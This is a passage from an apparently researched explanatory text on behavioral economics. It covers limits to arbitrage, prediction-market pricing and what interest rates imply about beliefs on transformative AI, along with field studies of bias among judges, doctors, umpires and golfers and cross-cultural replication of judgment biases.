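
R is the current value of each unit of money invested, and a measures how strongly investors react to results. Suppose a fund puts all of its $100 million into an asset that costs $80 and is worth $100. The price falls to $64, so R is 0.8. If a is 2, the fund shrinks to $60 million, because it has lost $20 million and its investors withdraw another $20 million. The fund now has less money to invest, even though the profit from buying the asset and holding it until it recovers has grown from 25 to 56 percent.

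The investors may be behaving sensibly, since they can't tell a good trader with bad luck from a bad trader. Something similar happened to the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had bet that the prices of Royal Dutch and Shell would converge. The gap was relatively large in August 1998, which might have been a reason to bet more, but the fund was losing money elsewhere and had to cut the bet.

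Traders sometimes get around these limits. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* describes investors with little capital who spent heavily on researching overvalued companies and then published their evidence. If the evidence persuades shareholders to sell, the price falls without anyone selling many shares short. This works best for facts that outsiders can check, such as whether a reported factory exists.

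### 3Com and Palm

On March 2, 2000, the network equipment company 3Com sold about 5 percent of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of handheld computers, to the public. It planned to give the remaining shares to its own shareholders later that year, about 1.525 Palm shares for each share of 3Com. At the end of Palm's first day of trading, Lamont and Thaler's figures were:

- Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share: 1.525 × $95.06 ≈ $144.97
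- Price of one 3Com share: $81.81
- Implied value of the rest of 3Com, per share: $81.81 − $144.97 = −$63.16

That implied a total value of about −$22 billion for a profitable business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities. 3Com's share price had fallen that day from $104.13. Newspapers explained the discrepancy the next morning, but the implied value stayed negative for 47 trading days.

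In theory, a trader could buy 100 shares of 3Com for $8,181 and sell 152.5 borrowed Palm shares for about $14,497. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares to its shareholders, she would use hers to replace the ones she had borrowed. She would keep the difference of about $6,316 and her 100 3Com shares.

Arbitrage was difficult because Palm shares were hard to borrow. 3Com could not lend the 95 percent that it held, and small investors' shares were slow to reach the lending market. Short sales were 19 percent of the publicly traded shares at the first count and 45 percent a month later. They peaked at 148 percent, which is possible because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it again. The gap narrowed as short sales grew, and closed when 3Com announced a date for handing over its shares. Informed traders could not easily lower a price that was too high, as in the laboratory market on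 base-rate neglect, where short selling was impossible.

The prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell later at a fixed price, give an idea of what short selling cost. On March 17, Palm traded at $55.25, but a trader using options to bet against it until November could do so only at the equivalent of selling a share for $39.12, or 29 percent less. That left little to gain, so Lamont and Thaler do not claim traders overlooked an easy profit. Lamont made money on a few brief gaps in option prices, but he and Thaler suspect these opportunities were small.

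Lamont and Thaler found the same mispricing in 6 of 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000, and all six involved technology companies. That rate is probably higher than normal, because technology shares were booming and companies may choose to sell part of a subsidiary when they think investors will overpay for it.

Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, argue that the prices made sense. Owners of traded Palm shares could lend them for a fee, which in the paper's data was as high as 60 percent a year. In their example, $28 of a traded share's $100 price could come from a year of these fees. The Palm shares held by 3Com earned no fees, so each would be worth only $72. 3Com could also have cancelled the planned distribution of its Palm shares. In an earlier study of 84 companies that seemed to be worth less than their subsidiaries, the prices never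 converged in 30 percent of cases.

Lending fees explain why traders could not close the gap, but not why anyone bought Palm shares and kept them without lending them. Somebody has to hold each share a company issues without lending it. Cherkes and colleagues reply that such an owner could be rational if he doubted that the handover would happen. But Lamont and Thaler calculate that he could have used options to get the same stake in Palm for 23 percent less, whatever 3Com did. It is therefore hard to explain keeping the shares as rational, except for owners who couldn't trade options. The case is good evidence that some investors overpaid and that arbitrage was slow to correct the price, but it doesn't show which bias, if any, made them overpay.

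### Return patterns that fade after publication

Most suspected mispricing is harder to prove because nobody knows the correct price. Thaler separates the claim that investors can't beat the market from the claim that its prices are right, though people often treat them as one. Mutual fund managers do not beat the market on average, which supports the first claim but doesn't show that prices are right.

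His example is a fund with the ticker symbol CUBA, which owned mostly US shares and nothing in Cuba. It usually traded at 10 to 15 percent below the value of its holdings. In December 2014, President Obama announced that he would ease relations with Cuba, and the fund's price jumped to 70 percent above the value of its holdings, which had hardly changed. The premium took about a year to disappear.

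For ordinary shares, researchers look for patterns in returns instead. "Value" shares, which are cheap compared with the company's profits or assets, have earned more than expensive "growth" shares. Behavioral economists think this happens because investors misjudge such companies. Fama and French argue that value shares are riskier and that the extra return compensates investors for the risk. Thaler replies that nobody has identified how they are riskier, and that by the traditional measure they tend to be safer.

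The pattern could also be a chance finding, since researchers have tested many patterns and journals are more likely to publish significant results. Thaler doubts that chance explains the evidence as a whole, because researchers have tested almost every kind of major company announcement, not just a few obscure ones.

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) compared the explanations by following 97 published patterns in stock returns through three periods: the years the original researchers studied, the years between then and publication, and the years after publication. Average returns were 26 percent lower in the second period than in the first, and 58 percent lower in the third than in the first. At those rates, a pattern that earned 10 percent a year in the first period would have earned 7.4 percent in the second and 4.2 percent in the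 third.

Chance findings should fade as soon as the original data end, so chance can explain roughly the first drop at most. The further drop after publication suggests that traders read the research and acted on it, because publication should not shrink a reward for risk. The remaining return may be a reward for risk, or mispricing that is too expensive to remove, since returns stayed higher among shares that are costly to trade. Either way, the return in the original study is a poor estimate of what an investor's bias costs today.

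### Overpriced long shots

Prediction markets make errors easier to measure because each contract eventually resolves according to whether an event happened. On Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States, a contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 5 cents should mean the event has a 5 percent chance.

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Prices were informative and became more accurate as trading neared its end, but they showed a favorite–longshot bias. Cheap contracts won too rarely for buyers to break even after fees, while expensive ones won often enough to earn them small profits. According to Whelan's summary of the paper, buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost very heavily on average.

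*The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, by a writer who posts as jonbecker, analyzes 72.1 million Kalshi trades from 2021 to 2025. Contracts priced at 5 cents won 4.18 percent of the time. The price was therefore within 1 percentage point of the actual frequency, but buyers still lost 16 percent of their stake on average. The relative error was larger for the rarest events. Buyers who paid 1 cent for "yes" lost 41 percent on average, which means these contracts won only about 0.59 percent of the time.

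A trader who wants to correct that price has to put up 99 cents to win 1 cent. She gains about 0.41 cents on average, or 0.4 percent of her stake, before fees. She also has to wait for the result, and one loss wipes out the profit from 99 wins, so even a large relative error may not be worth correcting.

Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that fees can produce a form of favorite–longshot bias even in a market whose prices would otherwise be exactly right. Buyers' losses after fees are therefore weaker evidence of misjudgment than a direct comparison of prices with results. In *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future*, Whelan predicts that both the biases and the fees will shrink over time.

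### What interest rates reveal about beliefs on AI

In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) to test whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that would greatly speed up economic growth or endanger humanity. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or to die before then, so either belief should raise real rates. But real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either such AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong.

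Their paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) develops the argument with standard economic theory. In its simplest form, the theory gives:

real interest rate = δ + γg + x

Here δ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. Suppose δ is 1 percent and γ is 1. The 30-year rate then depends on what investors expect:

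| Investors' belief | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| Growth stays at 1.5% a year | 2.5% |
| 10% chance that growth jumps to 10% a year after 20 years | 2.7% |
| Certainty that growth jumps to 10% a year after 20 years | 5.3% |
| 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, otherwise normal growth | 2.9% |
| 50% chance of extinction within 30 years, otherwise normal growth | 4.8% |

The second row averages the value of a promised dollar over the two possible futures: 0.9 × e^(−0.75) + 0.1 × e^(−1.6) ≈ 0.445, which corresponds to a rate of 2.7 percent. The boom has little effect on the rate because ordinary growth is nine times as likely and makes the promised dollar worth more.

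Low rates are therefore good evidence against a general belief that AI will soon transform the economy, but they don't show whether investors see a 10 percent chance or none, because government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily move rates by a few tenths of a point. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses the interest-rate argument as evidence that investors give such AI a low probability. On these figures, rates alone could not support an estimate below 1 percent.

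Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on rates depends on the kind of growth AI brings. If AI only made today's goods cheaper, people would have less reason to save. But if they expected it to produce a treatment that added decades of healthy life, they might save more to afford it, and rates could fall.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) notes that beliefs about AI should affect even assets not directly connected to it, such as US Treasury bonds. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term US bond yields tended to fall after major AI models came out in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. Under the standard theory, this would mean investors had come to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes. However, the sample covers few releases, and other news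 also moves bond yields.

The argument also assumes that traders with more accurate beliefs can profit from them. Suppose a trader is sure that AI will cause extinction in 20 years, while everyone else expects ordinary growth. She could sell long-term bonds short. If others came to agree with her and the 30-year rate rose from 2 to 5 percent, the price of a bond that pays $100 in 30 years would fall from about $55 to $23. She would make a large profit and have time to spend it. But if nobody changed their mind before the extinction, she would pay to hold her position every year and never profit from it, even though she was right.

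She could instead borrow money and spend it now, which would benefit her even if nobody else ever agreed with her. But lenders ask for collateral and want regular repayments long before the 20 years are over, so she could not borrow enough to move the interest rate. A trader who correctly predicts an economic boom lives to collect her profit, but it arrives when she and everyone else are already richer.

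Thaler's conditions include a date by which the truth is clear to all investors. A bet on extinction fails this condition because there is no date when the truth is clear and anyone can still be paid. The interest rate can still reflect what most savers believe, because people who expected to die soon would save less. But it is much weaker evidence of what the best-informed people believe, since they have so little to gain by trading on their beliefs.

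## Reading records of real high-stakes decisions

A market price combines many people's beliefs, so it rarely shows who made a mistake. Court files, hospital charts and sports statistics record individual choices by people doing their usual jobs. But nobody assigned the cases at random, and a judge or doctor who treats two cases differently usually has a reason.

Researchers therefore look for something that should make no difference to a decision, such as the previous applicant's result or a patient's birthday. If decisions vary with it, the researchers try to rule out explanations other than bias, such as a difference between the cases that the decision-maker could see but they could not. Such variation is easy to find in a large data set, so most disputes are about whether something other than bias explains it.

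### Heart surgery before and after an 80th birthday

A man who has a heart attack a week after turning 80 is medically almost the same as one who has it a week before. In *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery*, Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues (2020) used such patients to test for left-digit bias, the tendency to judge a number by its first digit, which is also why shops charge $4.99 rather than $5.

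Researchers studied heart attack patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, from 2006 to 2012. Of the 4,426 patients admitted in the two weeks before their 80th birthday, 7.0 percent had bypass surgery, compared with 5.3 percent of the 5,036 admitted in the two weeks after it. The gap was 1.7 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.7 to 2.7). No clinical guideline recommended operating less at 80. Surgery rates showed no such drop at the three birthdays on either side, so ordinary aging can't explain it.

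The two groups had similar recorded characteristics, but the later one was 14 percent larger. That is more than chance would produce, so the groups may have differed in some other way. If the 610 extra patients were all unfit for surgery, the rate among the rest would be 265 out of 4,426, or 6.0 percent. The gap would then be 1 point and no longer statistically significant. A surgeon who directs bypass operations, quoted in PBS's *How the psychology of a $4.99 price tag*, doubted that the analysis was detailed enough for him to judge whether to worry.

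More of the older group died within 30 days, 19.8 percent compared with 17.7 percent, but missed operations can't account for the whole 2.1-point difference. Only 1.7 in every 100 patients missed surgery because of the birthday, so even if an operation would have saved all of them, the death rate would have risen by 1.7 points. Chance, other treatments or differences between the patients must explain the rest.

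### The reason for a visit

Emergency doctors often read a short note about a patient before they see the patient. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 visits to US veterans' hospitals by people with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a blood clot in the lungs, which is dangerous. Although all the patients had heart failure, the nurse's note on the reason for the visit mentioned it in 4.1 percent of visits.

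After adjustment for differences between the patients, doctors tested for a clot in 8.8 percent of the visits where the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4 percent of the others. When they did test, they started about 15 minutes later if the note mentioned heart failure. Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same doctor, so the gap doesn't come from some doctors ordering more tests than others. They call the effect anchoring, in the broad medical sense of holding on to any early piece of information, not just an irrelevant number.

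Patients whose nurses mentioned heart failure in their notes tended to have a more severe form of it and fewer risk factors for clots, so doctors might have had good reason to test them less. Ly and colleagues checked this by counting all the clots that doctors diagnosed within 30 days. Doctors found clots in 1.2 percent of patients whose notes mentioned heart failure and 1.1 percent of those whose notes did not, which suggests that the mention of heart failure was of little use in predicting a clot.

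This check is useful but imprecise. The 95 percent interval includes a clot rate 0.23 percentage points lower among patients whose note mentioned heart failure, or about a fifth below the usual rate. Testing fell by a third, so a real difference in risk could justify part of the drop but probably not all of it. The note may also not be what influenced the doctors, since a patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing.

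### Judges, loan officers and umpires who avoid streaks

After granting a request, a judge who commits the gambler's fallacy may expect the next one to be weaker, even before reading it. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) looked for this pattern in three professions.

Chen and colleagues' court data cover 150,357 US asylum decisions by 357 judges between 1985 and 2013. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and each judge generally heard them in filing order. Judges granted 29 percent of requests, but were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant one after granting the previous one. The drop was 3.3 points when the two cases came on the same day and were of the same legal type, excluding judges who almost always ruled the same way. That group contains 23,990 decisions, according to slides the team presented in 2015. It is the narrowest of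 the four groups they examined, so 0.5 points is the better figure for asylum judges in general.

A judge with an informal quota would also refuse more people after granting asylum, but the order of recent decisions counts against this explanation. Judges who had refused one person and then granted one were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant the next request than judges who had just refused two. Judges who had granted one and then refused one had used up the same amount of any quota as the first group, yet they behaved no differently from judges who had refused two.

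An earlier draft by Chen and colleagues gives a formula for how many decisions the sequence changes:

share of decisions reversed = 2 × drop × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of requests that judges grant. For all asylum judges, the result is 2 × 0.005 × 0.29 × 0.71 ≈ 0.2 percent, or about 310 decisions in 28 years. Half would be refusals that should have been grants and half would be grants that should have been refusals, so nobody could detect the problem from the overall grant rate. In the narrow group, Chen and colleagues estimate that 1.6 percent of decisions were reversed. Both figures are estimates for a whole group, and the records don't show which applicants were affected.

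Baseball umpires' mistakes are easier to identify because cameras record where each pitch went. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call a strike if the pitch passed through a defined zone and a ball if it did not. In about 1.5 million calls from 2008 to 2012, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their last call had been a strike, even for pitches in the same place. Pitchers were slightly more likely to throw a strike after a called strike, which should have produced the opposite pattern. The effect was just as strong after calls that were obviously right, which suggests that umpires weren't making up for a doubtful call against the batting team.

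The evidence on loan officers comes from an experiment in India rather than from bank records. Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?* reports that 188 loan officers, with an average of ten years in banking, reviewed six old loan applications per session in random order. Their decisions affected no real borrower. Officers who earned the same amount for approving a good or a bad loan were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one. When pay depended on accuracy, the drop was much smaller and not statistically significant.

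This experiment's design gave officers a possible reason to alternate. Most sessions contained exactly four good applications and two bad ones, and in those sessions the next application was good 60 percent of the time after a good one and 80 percent of the time after a bad one. But nobody told the officers this. If they had worked it out, they should have alternated most when accuracy paid best, but that was when they alternated least.

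Better pay for accuracy made loan officers alternate less, although it did little for base-rate neglect among the students in Nairobi. This is probably because a loan officer already knows how to assess an application, and if she reads it more carefully, she has less need to guess from the previous one. Asylum judges with more experience also alternated less, and individual judges alternated less later in their careers. They may still have expected streaks to end but relied more on the evidence in each case.

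All three groups clearly tended to alternate, but the cause is less certain. Someone who has just seen a very strong application may find the next one weak by comparison, without holding any false belief about streaks. Chen and colleagues think the gambler's fallacy fits better, but accept that their data can't rule out this explanation.

### Putting for par

Professional golfers get immediate feedback and play for large prizes, so critics of bias research would expect them to make few systematic errors. Each hole has a par, the number of strokes a professional usually needs, and one stroke fewer is a birdie. The lowest total over 72 holes wins a tournament, and a missed putt adds one stroke to that total whether it was for par or for birdie.

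In *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?* (2011), Pope and Schweitzer analyzed more than 2.5 million putts by 421 golfers on the main US tour. From the same distance, golfers holed birdie putts about 2 percentage points less often than other putts. Pope and Schweitzer argue that golfers concentrate harder when a miss would feel like a loss against par. The gap did not depend on a golfer's world ranking.

In 2,828 pairs of putts on the same hole and day, taken from within an inch of each other, golfers made 88.0 percent of par putts and 83.5 percent of birdie putts. Matching putts this closely removes differences in slope, but golfers may still know more about the green when they putt for par. A par putt is often the golfer's second on that green, so he has just seen how the ball rolls. Controlling for earlier putts reduced the gap by 20 to 30 percent. Golfers can also learn by watching their approach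 shots land, and when Pope and Schweitzer accounted for the length of these shots, the gap was only 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points.

Later studies also find that golfers do better on par putts than on birdie putts. Lee (2026), in *Loss Aversion and Learning in Professional Golf Putting*, examined 104,281 putts on the Korean tour. The advantage shrank but did not disappear when Lee compared only first putts on a green, which suggests that learning from earlier putts explains part of it. Lee had no data on slopes, so some of the remaining gap could be because birdie putts were harder.

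Changing a hole's par is a cleaner test of loss aversion. The organizers of the US Open changed one hole at each of two courses from par 5 to par 4 without fundamentally altering it, so a score of five went from matching par to one over. Elmore and Urbaczewski (2021), in *Loss Aversion in Professional Golf*, found significant signs of loss aversion after these changes, although two holes are limited evidence. Targets other than par for a single hole also matter to golfers. Stone and Arkes (2016), in *Reference Points, Prospect Theory, and Momentum on the PGA Tour*, found similar effects for par over recent holes, the round and the tournament.

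Pope and Schweitzer calculated that closing the gap would save a golfer more than one stroke per tournament. For the top 20 golfers in 2007, one stroke per tournament was worth an average of about $640,000 a year. This figure probably overstates what the bias costs. Golfers who complete a tournament attempt about 45 birdie putts, so a gap of 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points adds only about a third of a stroke to their score. The calculation also assumes that rivals' scores stay the same, and that a golfer can concentrate harder on birdie putts without tiring, which Pope and Schweitzer question.

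### Selling a home at a loss

Home sellers have much less practice than golfers. Genesove and Mayer (2001), in *Loss Aversion and Seller Behavior*, studied apartment sales in downtown Boston in the 1990s, when many owners could expect to sell for less than they had paid. What an owner paid years ago should not affect what the apartment is worth today, but owners facing a loss raised their asking prices by 25 to 35 percent of the gap between the expected selling price and what they had paid.

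Suppose a woman bought an apartment for $250,000 and similar ones now sell for $200,000. Facing a $50,000 loss, she would ask for $12,500 to $17,500 more than an owner with no loss. Sellers facing losses received extra amounts equal to 3 to 18 percent of the loss, so she would eventually get $1,500 to $9,000 more. She would also probably wait longer for a buyer.

These sellers got a higher price by waiting, so it is unclear whether they made a mistake. That depends on whether the higher price made up for the delay. The effect on asking prices appeared among investors too, though it was half as large as among people who lived in their apartments.

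A high original price may also be a sign of quality. If the woman paid more because of a view that the records don't mention, she has a good reason to ask for more now. Newer Danish data help with this problem. In *Reference Dependence in the Housing Market* (2022), Steffen Andersen, Cristian Badarinza and colleagues found that unusually many homes sold for almost exactly what their owners had paid. Hidden quality would raise prices, but it would not make them cluster at the owners' purchase prices. The researchers estimated that losses affected sellers about 2.5 times as much as gains.

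### Parole rulings and meal breaks

The most famous study of this kind is one of the weakest at ruling out explanations other than bias. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, by eight Israeli judges. The judges took two food breaks a day, which divided the day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65 percent at the start of each session to nearly zero by the end. Many writers have concluded that hungry judges refuse parole.

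That conclusion holds only if the cases late in a session are similar to the early ones. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard argued in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* (2011) that they were different. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with lawyers. If judges heard every prisoner with a lawyer first, the success rate would fall from 35 to 15 percent during the session, even if hunger did not affect the judges.

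This ordering could produce a fall of about 20 points, but not one from 65 percent to nearly zero. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. But the length of rulings could also contribute, since favorable ones took about 7.4 minutes on average and unfavorable ones about 5.2. Suppose a judge has six minutes left before lunch and can tell from the file roughly how long a case will take. She will start a case that looks like a quick refusal and leave a likely approval until after the break. The last rulings of the session will then nearly all be refusals, even though she treats every prisoner the same way.

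Andreas Glöckner simulated this kind of scheduling in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016). He found that it could produce a substantial drop even if hunger didn't affect the rulings, and concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect. The simulation doesn't prove that the judges planned their sessions this way, or that hunger had no effect.

The drop is suspiciously large. If hunger almost eliminated parole before lunch, lawyers would probably have noticed and competed for the early slots. The records support the claim that refusals became more common as a session went on, but they are poor evidence that hunger was the reason. The asylum study is stronger because the courts had a rule for the order of cases, and Chen and colleagues also controlled for the time of day.

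### Nudges in government programs

Governments use findings about biases to design nudges, such as reminder letters and simpler forms, and some test them with randomized trials in their ordinary work. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos collected all 126 trials by two large US nudge units, covering 23 million people, and compared them with nudge trials in academic journals:

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
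|---|---|---|
| Average increase in the share of people who took the intended action | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Increase relative to people who were not nudged | 33.4% | 8.0% |

The nudge units' results include the nudges that failed. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the difference between these results and those of academic trials to selective publication in journals, which the small size of many academic trials made worse. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges, because the two groups of trials covered different subjects and used different methods of influence.

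A letter that raises participation by 1.4 points can still be worthwhile, though an official who expected 8.7 points would probably be disappointed. A letter costs very little, and sending it to a million people would lead another 14,000 to take part.

Selective reporting is also a problem in studies of existing records. The studies of judges, surgeons and golfers are well known partly because their results were surprising, so they don't fairly represent how much biases affect professional decisions.

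### Detectable and costly biases

With millions of records, researchers can detect a bias too small to matter much. The standard error of Pope and Schweitzer's 2-point estimate was less than a twentieth of a point. That precision doesn't show how much a missed putt matters or rule out explanations other than bias.

| Decision | Compared with | Drop, in points | Drop relative to the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
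| Judge grants asylum after a grant | After a refusal | 0.5 | 2% |
| Umpire calls a strike after a strike | After a ball | 0.9 | 3% |
| Golfer makes a birdie putt | Par putt | 0.6 to 2 | 1 to 3% |
| Surgeon operates just after the 80th birthday | Just before it | 1.7 | 24% |
| Doctor tests for a clot when the note mentions heart failure | Note doesn't mention it | 4.6 | 34% |

The relative drops are much larger for the doctors, but they apply to fewer cases. Only about 4,400 of the veterans' visits had notes that mentioned heart failure. With a drop of 4.6 percentage points, doctors tested about 200 fewer of these patients over eight years and probably missed about seven clots that they would otherwise have found during the emergency visit. Ly and colleagues don't know whether the delays harmed anyone, and they expect this bias to cause only a small part of all delayed diagnoses.

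The decisions that biases change also tend to be close ones. The effect on umpires was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the zone than for obvious ones. If a surgeon is unsure whether to operate, the two treatments may be almost equally good for the patient, so it may do little harm if the choice depends on whether the patient has just had a birthday.

An umpire's errors affect both teams and partly cancel out over a game. The asylum judges' errors cancel out only in the average grant rate, and an applicant who loses a close case because the judge granted the previous one may face prison or death in the country she fled.

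## Checking whether the result holds in other countries and cultures

The surgeons, judges, golfers and home sellers in these records lived in rich countries, most of them in the United States. Laboratory studies of judgment biases draw their participants from much the same countries. Anyone applying either kind of evidence to a Chinese official or a Nigerian engineer therefore needs to know how much a result depends on where people grew up.

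### What the WEIRD critique established

In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the term WEIRD and made the best-known case against generalizing from Western samples. They cited a count of participants in leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007. Western industrialized countries, with 12 percent of the world's population, supplied 96 percent of the samples, and the United States supplied 68 percent of the participants. In the main journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

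Henrich and colleagues argued that people in different societies often respond differently and that Westerners tend to be at one extreme, so results from a narrow sample may not hold elsewhere. One of their examples is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. It is relevant here because Tversky and Kahneman compared biases to visual illusions. Researchers in the 1960s measured the illusion in 16 societies. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no detectable illusion. The researchers suspected that growing up among square corners makes people susceptible to it. Even an error that financial incentives don't remove may therefore depend on a person's surroundings.

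Little of the evidence in the review concerns errors of judgment. The review covers topics such as fairness, cooperation, spatial reasoning and moral reasoning, but not anchoring, framing or base-rate neglect. One paragraph discusses choices about risk and delay, but the differences it describes are in preferences rather than errors. In one study, two groups from industrialized societies avoided gambles over gains, while two groups from small-scale societies preferred them. In another, the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon discounted future rewards ten times as steeply as Westerners.

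The critique is therefore a reason not to assume a bias is universal without checking, but it is not evidence that framing effects or base-rate neglect occur only in the West.

Sampling has changed slowly. When Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett repeated the count for 2014 to 2018, the American share had fallen to just over 60 percent, mostly because more samples came from other Western countries. Some teams now run the same test in dozens of countries at once, which is a bigger change.

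### Choices about risk and delay

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. It rests on patterns such as the certainty effect. Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under standard theory the preference should not change.

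In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) repeated the original choices, which form 13 contrasts of this kind. They tested 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages and changed only the sums of money. The results replicated for 94 percent of the questions and 12 of the 13 contrasts, although some effects were weaker than in the original and results varied between countries. This is strong evidence that the patterns appear well beyond the original samples, but it is weaker on how large they will be in any one country.

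Multi-country studies of loss aversion have found similar results. Mei Wang, Marc Oliver Rieger and Thorsten Hens surveyed students in 53 countries and found more loss aversion in individualistic cultures, with the highest levels in Eastern Europe and the lowest in Africa. Olivier L'Haridon and Ferdinand Vieider measured the risk preferences of nearly 3,000 students in 30 countries. In every country, choices depended on whether outcomes counted as gains or losses, but the strength of this effect varied considerably.

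In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Pascu, Rutherford and colleagues (2022) tested how 13,629 people in 61 countries chose between receiving money sooner and receiving more later. A typical question, according to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Economic Inequality and Instability Impacts Long-Term Decision-Making Around the World*, was whether they would rather have $500 today or $550 in 12 months. The researchers also looked for five kinds of anomaly, such as choosing the earlier sum when it is available today but the later one when both are a year further off. People showed these anomalies at similar rates across the diverse sample. Extreme or inconsistent choices were more common where inequality and inflation were high.

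Inflation makes a preference for immediate money hard to interpret. If prices rise by 50 percent in a year, $550 paid at the end of it buys only what $367 buys today. Someone who takes $500 now instead has made the better choice, but a researcher who ignored inflation would record it as unusual impatience.

### Many Labs 2 and its critics

The largest comparison of different kinds of effect is *Many Labs 2*, by Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018). They repeated 28 published experiments, each in about half of 125 samples with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Several concern judgment or choice:

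| Effect | Original d | d in Many Labs 2 | Samples with a significant effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence bias, WEIRD samples | 2.47 | 1.81 | 100% |
| Correspondence bias, less WEIRD samples | 0.74 | 1.84 | 100% |
| False consensus: overestimating how many people share one's choice | 0.99 | 1.18 | 100% |
| Less-is-better effect, as with the bundles of sports cards | 0.69 | 0.78 | 89% |
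| Framing: a saving looks bigger on a cheap item | 1.08 | 0.40 | 45% |
| Anchoring on a number in a product's name | 0.30 | 0.04 | 5% |

Correspondence bias means inferring people's real opinions from what they say even when they had no choice about saying it. In the original experiment, participants read an essay on the death penalty and learned that its writer had been told which side to take. Americans still attributed that view to the writer, much more than Japanese students did. Henrich and colleagues cited this experiment as evidence that the bias is weaker in East Asia. However, the experiment had only 107 participants, and *Many Labs 2* found no such gap between its WEIRD and less WEIRD groups of countries. The less WEIRD group combines many countries, so this result doesn't show what Japanese participants would do.

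The samples behind the framing row averaged roughly 120 people, and about four in ten samples of that size would show no significant effect even if the true effect were 0.40. None showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The anchoring row is a poor guide to anchoring in general, because participants saw a phone called the P97 or the P17 before estimating its sales. That is a much weaker prompt than Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune.

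Klein and colleagues concluded that results varied little between WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures. In *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) replied that their project had little chance of detecting variation between cultures. They point out that 39 percent of the participants were in the United States, and that every site was either a university or Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The division into two groups was also crude, since it put Chile with Germany and Sweden but South Africa with China and India.

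On a measure of cultural distance based on surveys of values and beliefs, countries range up to about 0.3 from the United States, but 91 percent of the samples scored below 0.15. If an effect weakened steadily with distance and disappeared at 0.3, those samples would still show more than half of the effect found in the United States, and a small sample could easily miss the decline.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalyzed the data with this finer measure, and their conclusions hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reanalysis still covered only the people who took part in the original study. *Many Labs 2* therefore supports the claim that these effects are similar among students and online workers in countries culturally fairly close to the United States.

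Students in different countries resemble each other more than the general populations do, because they have passed exams, read easily and often had practice with abstract puzzles. Henrich and colleagues cite a review of thousands of studies in which students and other adults differed in the direction or size of the effect on about half of the topics. Students also differ from place to place. In experiments on contributing to a common pot, students in about half of the places tested paid to punish people who had contributed more than they themselves had, which Western students hardly ever did. A difference between student samples is therefore informative, but similar results don't show what farmers or ministers would do.

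### The Hadza and the endowment effect

The clearest case of a bias that depends on people's circumstances comes from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. They own little more than they can carry, and someone with two knives can expect other people to demand one. By 2010, 10 to 20 cars of tourists a week were visiting the area around the village of Mangola in the high season, paying for hunts and buying bows and arrows. Tourists rarely visited the camps farther away around Lake Eyasi.

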